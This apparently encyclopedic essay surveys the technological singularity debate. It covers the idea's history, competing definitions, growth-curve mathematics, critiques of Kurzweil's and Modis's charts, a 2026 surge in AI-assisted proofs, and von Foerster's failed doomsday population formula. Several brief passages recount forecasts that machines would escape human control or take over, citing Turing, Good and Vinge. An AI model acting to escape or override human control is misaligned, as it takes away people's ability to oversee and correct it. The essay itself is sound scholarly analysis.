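# The dispute over the technological singularity: past trends, self-improving AI and human control

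## What is the singularity, and what do researchers disagree about?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. Most versions of the prediction assume either that technological change has long been speeding up and will continue to do so, or that machines that can design better machines will set off a runaway process. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers dispute both assumptions and disagree about what would count as a singularity.

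News reports show the confusion over what "singularity" means. In July, ABC News reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had declared that the singularity had arrived (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, later told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that it had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) pointed to AI systems working at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. In December, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman considered it only about to begin. No measurement can settle which claim is right until the speakers say what event they mean.

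### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on game theory and early electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

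Ulam reports only that one sentence, which paraphrases a conversation and mentions neither a date nor thinking machines. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, credits von Neumann with forecasting the singularity's arrival, but Ulam's phrase "gives the appearance" is too weak to support that claim. The obituary also gives some reason for caution about forecasting. Ulam thought that von Neumann's deep knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Von Neumann anticipated the events leading to the Second World War well, but afterwards he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once.

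In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. Eden traces the metaphor instead to black holes, where density becomes infinite at the centre and no light escapes from inside a boundary called the event horizon. That origin fits later writers better than Ulam, whose phrase "essential singularity" is a standard term in the study of complex functions. Both images survive in the literature, with the mathematical one suggesting a growth curve that rises to infinity and the black hole suggesting a boundary past which nobody can see.

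In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers soon after they appeared and at some stage to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good then described how machines might overtake humans in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed 1978 as the date. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

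Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form people still quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under their control.

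The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good had predicted. He was more accurate about its design, since he said the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. The steps of his argument don't fully establish its conclusion. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can produce an improved successor, but the definition doesn't specify how large the improvement would be or how long it would take.

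Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's term. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first publication of the idea. He set it out more fully ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. So that the deadline would not keep moving, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

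Vinge saw four possible routes to the singularity: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, or a biological improvement of the brain. His predicted dates relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He argued for a rupture by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests designs by whether animals survive, while humans can run the tests in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such tests faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals.

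Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking only of ordinary progress. He wrote that if the singularity failed to happen, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and the world would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up".

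The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its widest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel. The book describes a future in which people merge with their technology. Kurzweil argued mainly from long exponential trends, especially in the amount of computation that a dollar buys, whereas Good had reasoned from what a clever machine could do.

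### Three meanings that conflict

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to separate them. His essay, first published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), distinguishes three schools and gives each a modest "core claim" and an ambitious "strong claim".

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version of this view is that change follows smooth curves, and forecasters can say with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong version is that nobody can predict anything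 about that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being as clever as it is. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the school of the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

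The core claims support one another, but the strong claims cannot all be true. Change may have sped up, smarter minds may make the future strange, and the making of smarter minds may feed on itself, all at the same time. The conflicts between the strong claims appear if a forecaster extends Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years, to the year 2099, and expects machines to pass human intelligence well before then. If the strong horizon claim holds, the later part of that forecast is worthless, because it depends on the choices of minds that the forecaster cannot predict. If the strong explosion claim holds, the forecast is too slow, because human engineers thinking at the speed of neurons produced the old doubling time, and machines working at the speed of transistors would shorten it. The explosion and horizon claims are also in tension, because the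 first predicts that intelligence will surge until it nears physical limits, while the second implies that no one can predict what happens after machines surpass us.

Of the three, the strong horizon claim looks the weakest, because someone who knows what a machine is aiming at can predict the outcome without predicting the steps. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a weak player who can't predict any of those moves can still predict that Deep Blue will win. People have continued to mix the meanings since the essay. Clark, for example, called the 2026 lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" but used it to tell the audience what to expect.

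### The parts of a singularity hypothesis

Eden, Moor and colleagues put together the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) to get advocates and critics to answer each other, and it includes critics' replies to many of the essays. Its definition of a singularity hypothesis is broad enough to cover all these writers. As the philosopher David Thorstad restates it, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad uses this definition to isolate the version he attacks, in which the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems.

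Researchers have based their arguments about the singularity on different quantities. Good used intelligence, and Kurzweil used computations per second for a fixed sum of money. The economist Robin Hanson has used economic growth, and the physicist Eric Chaisson the energy that flows through each gram of a system. The choice matters because evidence about one quantity is not in itself evidence about another. A chart showing that computing is getting cheaper, for instance, is evidence about machine intelligence only when combined with a premise about how much intelligence a given amount of computing produces.

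A researcher can also reject the discontinuity but accept the rest. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts both the acceleration and the coming of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. But he denies that its arrival would matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier rises in complexity. Eden's later formula explicitly includes superintelligence, which the 2012 definition had left implicit. This matches Vinge's view that technical riches alone would not qualify as a singularity.

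Thorstad collects some answers to the question of how large the break must be. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither answer includes a unit of measurement. People can rank minds on particular tasks, but "a thousand times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, so anyone whose argument relies on such a multiple needs to define it.

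Eden and colleagues also separate two scenarios that share the name. In the first, which is the subject of most of the current dispute, software becomes superintelligent through an intelligence explosion. In the second, people become superintelligent by enhancing their own cognition until their descendants escape ageing, disease and the present limits of thought. Some authors expect these descendants to keep a biological core; others expect working copies of human brains running on computers. Eden blames much of the public confusion on using one name for both scenarios, because writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as salvation. But Vinge, who hoped that enhancement would be safer, reported a reviewer's objection that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and conceded that some of his own proposals were a little frightening.

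### Four kinds of growth

The word "accelerating" is ambiguous, and much of the argument depends on which curve a writer means by it. Four simple curves are enough to follow the argument. In the examples below, y is the quantity, t is time in any unit, and every curve starts at y = 0.1 and first doubles at t = 5.

Linear growth adds the same amount in each unit of time, as in y = 0.1 + 0.02t, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in equal times. For example, y = 0.1 × 2^(t/5) doubles every 5 units. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. For example, y = 1/(10 − t) is 0.1 at t = 0, 0.2 at t = 5, 0.4 at t = 7.5 and 0.8 at t = 8.75, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Logistic growth, or the S-curve, looks roughly exponential while y is small and then flattens towards a ceiling, as in y = 1/(1 + 9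 × (4/9)^(t/5)), which has a ceiling of 1.

| Time at which y reaches | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 75 |
| Exponential | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.375 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1 | 0 | 5 | 11.0 | 22.1 | never |

Someone who measured y only at t = 0 and t = 5 could not tell the four curves apart. More data would help, but the exponential and logistic curves stay close for some time, so a forecast may be published before they diverge.

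The curves differ in how their percentage growth rate changes. Under exponential growth the quantity rises by a constant percentage, as money does at a fixed rate of interest. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rises too. In this example the growth per unit of time equals y², so the quantity grows at a rate of 10 percent when y is 0.1 and 80 percent when y is 0.8. At t = 10 the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the equation, not a forecast of infinite wealth or intelligence, and a real quantity that has followed the curve must depart from it before that date. Under logistic growth the percentage shrinks as the quantity nears its ceiling. Logistic growth is fastest at the halfway point, here y = 0.5, and slows after it. One old definition, which Yudkowsky found in a list of questions and answers by the futurist group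 the Extropians, put the singularity at this point of fastest progress, just before the slowdown begins.

An exponential curve, by contrast, has no special date, because it looks flat on the left and steep on the right of any chart. Kurzweil's 2045 is therefore the year in which the trend was to pass a level he had chosen, and a different level would give a different year. Thorstad adds that exponential growth speeds up only in absolute terms, since its percentage rate stays constant, and that it is often too slow for an explosion. Intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, although it would take only twenty if it doubled every two years. Most theorists of the intelligence explosion therefore assume growth that is faster than exponential. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand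 times its starting level before the eighteenth month, and approaches infinity at month 18.

### Five separate disputes

Eden (2010) drew up questions for a conference on the singularity in Munich, including what exactly the hypothesis claims, whether evidence could refute it, and what, if anything, is accelerating. People who argue about "the singularity" are often answering different questions like these, and answering one does little to settle the others.

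Historians and statisticians can study whether change has really sped up, and the answer may vary with the quantity measured. Even if it has, the acceleration may not last, because growth that follows an S-curve also speeds up at first and then levels off. Eden and colleagues separate these two issues in what they call the Argument from Acceleration. Its first premise is that technological progress has long been accelerating. Its second is that progress will keep accelerating for at least several more decades, which needs its own supporting reasons.

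The third issue is whether self-improving AI would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on historical trends, so a reader can reject every chart in Kurzweil's book and still accept the argument. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good enough reason to expect runaway growth to follow.

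Whether people could control superintelligent machines is a separate question. Good made such control a condition of a happy outcome. Vinge thought that people could not keep the machines confined and that competition would defeat any ban. Someone who thinks a singularity is likely but manageable will want different policies from someone who thinks it is unlikely but catastrophic.

The fifth dispute is about whether the singularity deserves serious discussion. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about readers who regarded the whole subject as "geek religion", and Eden complained in 2016 that critics were attacking the legitimacy of the debate. A field's reputation is poor evidence for or against claims about growth rates, though it has considerably influenced who studies them.

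## Has change really been speeding up?

Kurzweil's case for the singularity depends on the claim that change has long been speeding up. His two main pieces of evidence are the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys and a chart of major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) gave the reasoning behind both exhibits in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that evolution uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. He considered technology a continuation of biological evolution that follows the same rule. Money adds a second feedback, in his view, because people put more resources into a process as it becomes more effective, and the growth rate then grows exponentially too. Any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually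 exhausts its potential, and a new paradigm then replaces it.

Kurzweil expects a new method to turn up when the old one is exhausted, mainly because this has already happened at least four times in computing. His argument doesn't guarantee that it will happen again, so "law" is a strong word for a generalisation from history that is only as good as the historical evidence.

For computing, the evidence of acceleration is good. Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how much speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms, starting with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, followed by relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On a chart where a constant doubling time would give a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between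 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil also built a small model to explain the curve. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use computers to design computers. Then dW/dt = kW, and both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(nt), the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W, and the growth rate itself rises over time. But Kurzweil chose the constants of his final formula to match the same twentieth-century machines, so the good fit isn't independent evidence for the mechanism.

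The doubling time did not keep shrinking. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, released between 2006 and 2021. They found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil studied a different mix of machines, and the price of the simplified arithmetic that AI uses has fallen faster than this. Still, their result looks like ordinary exponential growth, without the extra acceleration that Kurzweil saw in the twentieth century.

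In The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier accepted that computers were getting bigger and faster but denied that this meant computer science was improving exponentially. He saw the history of science as a series of bursts, with physics advancing rapidly around 1900 and biology at the time he was writing. Kurzweil had claimed that the whole twentieth century achieved only about 25 years of progress at the pace of 2000, but nobody has defined a unit of progress that would let anyone check that figure.

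### How the milestone chart works

Kurzweil's other piece of evidence is a chart that tries to cover all of history, which he called "Countdown to Singularity" in his 2005 book. Using a list of great events he chose, it plots the gap between each event and the next against how long ago the first of the two happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies by ten. (On an ordinary scale, everything since the dinosaurs would fit in the last 2 percent of the chart.) The points fall close to a straight line, from a gap of two billion years after the origin of life to one of fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

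*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives dates for the milestones that make up the line. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, combined thirteen sources into 28 "canonical" milestones. Kurzweil used them in his book, although Modis rejects the singularity. Six of the milestones are enough to show the pattern.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Wait divided by age |
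|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 0.48 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.75 |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 0.43 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.59 |
| Modern physics, electricity, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

The value in the final column is between about a third and three quarters for all but the last of the 27 waits in the full list, although the milestones' ages run from 15.5 billion years down to 100 years. Each of these waits took up roughly half of the time then remaining before the present. If every wait took exactly half of the time left, infinitely many milestones would fit in before today.

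Kurzweil calls this growth exponential, but his chart shows hyperbolic growth, as *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out. According to that re-analysis, the pattern is hard to see because he plotted the time to the next event instead of the rate at which events occur. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at the present simply because the horizontal axis counts years back from the present.

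### Objections to the chart

The common complaint that almost anything looks straight on a chart with two logarithmic axes is half right. If great events had come at a steady pace, the waits would be about the same at every age and the line would be flat, so the slope is informative, but the straightness is much less so. The wait after a milestone can't be longer than the milestone's age, because the next one has also happened by now, and this keeps every point below a diagonal. Picking about three events for each factor of ten in age, as Modis's list does, puts most of the points just beneath it. A chart that covers ten powers of ten also makes errors hard to see, since a wait that is wrong by a factor of two moves a point by only 3 percent of the chart's height.

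The blogger Kevin Drum noticed a different problem in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). Kurzweil's line stopped some decades before the present, and when Drum extended it, the singularity seemed to be due immediately, not 40 years away as the book had predicted. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, generalized the point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that the inventors of radio or the builders of the first cities would also have found it in their own time.

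Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only when the time axis is linear, and even then only after checking that new paradigms are available to sustain the growth. He said the milestone charts were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had sped up in the past. That is a fair answer, but it means that a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" can't be used to predict when the singularity will happen. It doesn't affect the claim that change sped up in the past, which Kelly accepted anyway.

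The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events in Kurzweil's chart, which lists mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations. He pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions. A chart of the steps leading to cows would have matched Kurzweil's line for most of its length.

In his book, Kurzweil responds to the charge of arbitrary selection by plotting fifteen lists of key events, from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The lists differ on dates and events, which thickens the plotted line but doesn't change its slope. I think this shows that Kurzweil didn't pick events to suit his theory.

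It does not answer Myers's objection, because the compilers were all human and all traced the path that led to humans. The fifteen lists are also not fully independent, since two are Modis's own.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, suggested why honest compilers would agree. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), he proposed that people and history books give about equal space to successively longer stretches of the past, so the last decade gets about as much as the century before it, and that century about as much as the millennium before that. Distant events would then look sparse because people remember fewer of them.

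*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives a short proof that this habit is enough to produce Kurzweil's line. Suppose a compiler spaces events evenly along a timeline marked 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago. Each event's age is then a constant multiple of the next one's, so the gap between two neighbouring events is a constant fraction of the older one's age, which is the pattern in the table. In the essay's example, a writer in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth, whereas a modern compiler reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation".

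The fifteen lists can't refute this objection, because all their compilers looked back from roughly the same date. But the proof shows only that biased memory alone could produce the line, and real acceleration could produce it too. Old lists would help to distinguish between these explanations. If memory is responsible, a list from 1800 should show events crowded just before 1800, and later compilers should have dropped most of those events.

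### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, counted innovations and reached the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and by 2005 had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. Huebner also divided US patents by the US population and found that patents per person peaked in 1915.

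Huebner's choice to count innovations per head matters a great deal because the world's population grew from somewhat under 0.6 billion in 1600 to about 6.5 billion in 2005. The same rate per person means about four innovations a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, so by his own figures the total pace rose more than tenfold. The total is a better measure of how fast the world is changing than the rate per head, which is more useful for measuring how productive people are at inventing. The *Special Present fallacy* essay had argued earlier that population growth alone could explain the faster pace of historical events over the last two thousand years.

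Critics also attacked the list. Kurzweil called it arbitrary, which is a reasonable complaint, though his own milestone chart has the same weakness. The futurist John Smart argued that much recent innovation happens inside machines, where users and historians don't notice it. Historians also need time to recognise what mattered, so a book published in 2004 probably undercounts innovations from the preceding decades. This bias is opposite to Schmidhuber's, and nobody knows which is larger.

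US patents per person have risen above the 1915 peak that Huebner identified. The US patent office granted about 43,000 patents in 1915, when the country had 100 million people, and about 354,000 in 2019, when it had 328 million. Americans received a little under half of the 2019 patents, but even counting only those, the rate per person was higher than in 1915. This doesn't show that Americans have become more inventive, because patent law now covers more kinds of invention and companies file patents for strategic reasons.

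### Modis's missing milestones

Modis tests the idea of a singularity by estimating how much complexity each of the 28 milestones added. He treats a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the length of the quiet period that followed, and he assumes that all 28 are equally important. The complexity each one added is therefore inversely proportional to the wait for the next. An exponential curve and an S-curve fit these estimates about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the most recent point.

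The curves give very different dates for the next milestones. The exponential predicted new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis reports that none of these appeared, and that the past 25 years brought many small advances but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. The S-curve, which he prefers, predicts the next two around 2033 and 2078.

Unlike most claims in the debate, this prediction gives specific dates. But Modis chooses what counts as a milestone, and he often combines many events into one. His milestone for the turn of the twentieth century includes modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. He suggests that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars, could make up a single milestone in 2033. With groups that large, almost any number of advances could occur without adding to the count.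 It is also hard to see how anyone could have distinguished a milestone of 2020 from one of 2021.

The failed forecast also comes from Modis's exponential, not from Kurzweil. On that curve, complexity roughly doubles with each milestone, so each wait is about half the one before: 6.5 years, then 3.1, then 1.5. The waits add up to little more than twelve years, so infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2022. Kurzweil's date for the singularity was 2045, and he had told Drum that a similar extension of the trend was invalid. The missing milestones are good evidence that the line on the chart did not continue, but weaker evidence that change has stopped speeding up.

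Kurzweil and Modis both rely on the assumption that the milestones are equally important. If the internet mattered less than the origin of complex cells, then the short gaps between recent milestones reflect a lower standard for inclusion, and neither the acceleration Kurzweil sees nor the decline Modis predicts follows from them.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because a problem's status changes when someone proves or disproves it. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had settled 32 in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the recently solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which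 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's Claude models.

Ranking problems by mentions avoids some of the trouble with milestones. Someone compiling milestones decides in hindsight which events were great, while this ranking reflects the choices of many mathematicians writing for their own purposes. The list also has a fixed length, so it still includes the 68 unsolved problems. Announcements of successes often omit the number of problems tried. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had tried about 4,000, a success rate of 9 percent.

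A raw count of solved problems can mislead in other ways. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. In some cases the solution was years old and someone had only rediscovered or verified it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems, for instance by asking for an extremely remote digit of pi, and that solving most of them would teach us nothing. Counting only much-discussed problems removes most of these uninformative ones.

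Mentions are still an imperfect measure of importance. Old and easily stated problems tend to have more of them, and a solution leads to new papers, so a ranking that included those papers would favour solved problems. Other lists use different standards. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of problems sorted into tiers by mathematicians' opinions, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare the importance of problems in pairs. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of the ProofAtlas 500, so the surge doesn't depend on counting mentions. It also doesn't consist mainly of counterexamples, which some people consider easier for machines to find. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

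The surge came too late for the exponential forecast that Modis tested to be right, and he had allowed for a milestone involving AI around 2033. The surge fits less well with his view that change is at its peak and about to slow, because the pace in this one field over six months was at least sixteen times the previous annual record.

Mathematics is unusual, however, because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or clinical trial, and a computer can often check it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, although he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. A surge in proofs is therefore weak evidence about the pace of change in medicine, transport or daily life, just as cheaper computing did not show that everything else was speeding up.

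Even within mathematics, the measure can't keep rising for long. Tao compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, because the supply of possible problems is infinite but the useful ones can run short. At the pace of late 2026, mathematicians and machines would solve the remaining 68 problems on djbinder's list in little more than a year.

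## Can an accelerating trend be projected into the future?

Extrapolation means predicting future values by extending a pattern fitted to past data. It assumes that whatever produced the pattern will continue to do so, and even a good record of past acceleration can't test that assumption. In one famous extrapolation, a 1960 paper predicted that world population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

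### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted a curve to them, in which N is the number of people and t is the date in years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical gap between an estimate and the curve was about 7 percent. The curve is hyperbolic, with its finite-time singularity at 2026.87.

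Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, chose the exact day as a joke. The fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, and he looked near the middle of that range for a Friday the thirteenth. This account comes from a report in the journal *Science*, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The day was also his birthday.

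Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, which produces an S-curve, and such curves had closely matched the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues based their curve on the argument that people are different because they can communicate. In their view, animals that can't cooperate compete for food and space, while people form coalitions and in effect act as a single team against nature. A larger population may then be better at keeping its members alive.

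The paper assumes that the growth rate per person is a = a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. The whole population then grows at the rate dN/dt = aN = a₀N^(1+1/k). The data gave k = 0.99, which makes growth almost proportional to N², so twice as many people add about four times as many each year. Solving the equation gives the hyperbola above.

The three engineers were confident about the date, though not the exact day. They calculated that, using the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The engineers had to extend the record by only 4 percent, from 1958 to 2027.

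That 4 percent is measured in calendar years, which is the wrong unit for a curve whose growth comes mostly in the last few. The forecast went far beyond the evidence when measured in doublings. The fitted curve doubles nearly five times between the year 0 and 1958, more than three times between 1958 and 2020, and infinitely many times in the seven years after that.

### How the formula failed

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which the world population passed each billion, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives 7.79 billion for 2020. The table compares these figures with the formula. The growth columns show average yearly growth since the previous row.

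| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth in formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 6.8% | 1.3% |

The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. The real population has passed 8 billion, as Gibbs (2026) noted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, published on that date.

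For three decades the formula underestimated the world's population. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The public health expert Harold Dorn was also wrong when he predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

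The slowdown appeared in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. Johansen and Sornette put the rate's peak at 2.1 percent a year, in 1970, and it has since fallen, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. The total stayed near the curve for two more decades because the population had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s and the surplus took time to disappear. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether an acceleration is continuing, because the total can stay near the curve for years after the acceleration has ended.

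Population growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell, not because food or space ran out. In 1960 medicine and sanitation had cut death rates in much of the world while birth rates remained high, but that gap later narrowed. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reported that the world's fertility had probably dropped below the level needed to replace each generation by 2026.

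Cohen's criticism applies better to von Foerster's equation than to the paper that presented it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected something to hold population down. The last section of von Foerster's paper does propose a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and estimates that keeping the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half. People later made roughly that cut, but the equation had no term for it, so the forecast could not take it into account.

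The margin of error does not account for this kind of mistake either. If the date moves to the late end of its range and the other constants stay the same, the formula still gives about 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number. The 5.5-year margin measured how precisely the old estimates fixed the date, assuming the formula had the right shape. It left out the chance that the shape was wrong, which turned out to be the larger risk.

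### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

A forecaster who fits an exponential curve runs a similar risk, because the data may come from the early part of an S-curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. It might grow exponentially, as 2^t, or follow a logistic curve with ceiling L, as y = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t)). The table compares exponential growth with logistic curves that have ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

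| Year | Exponential | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

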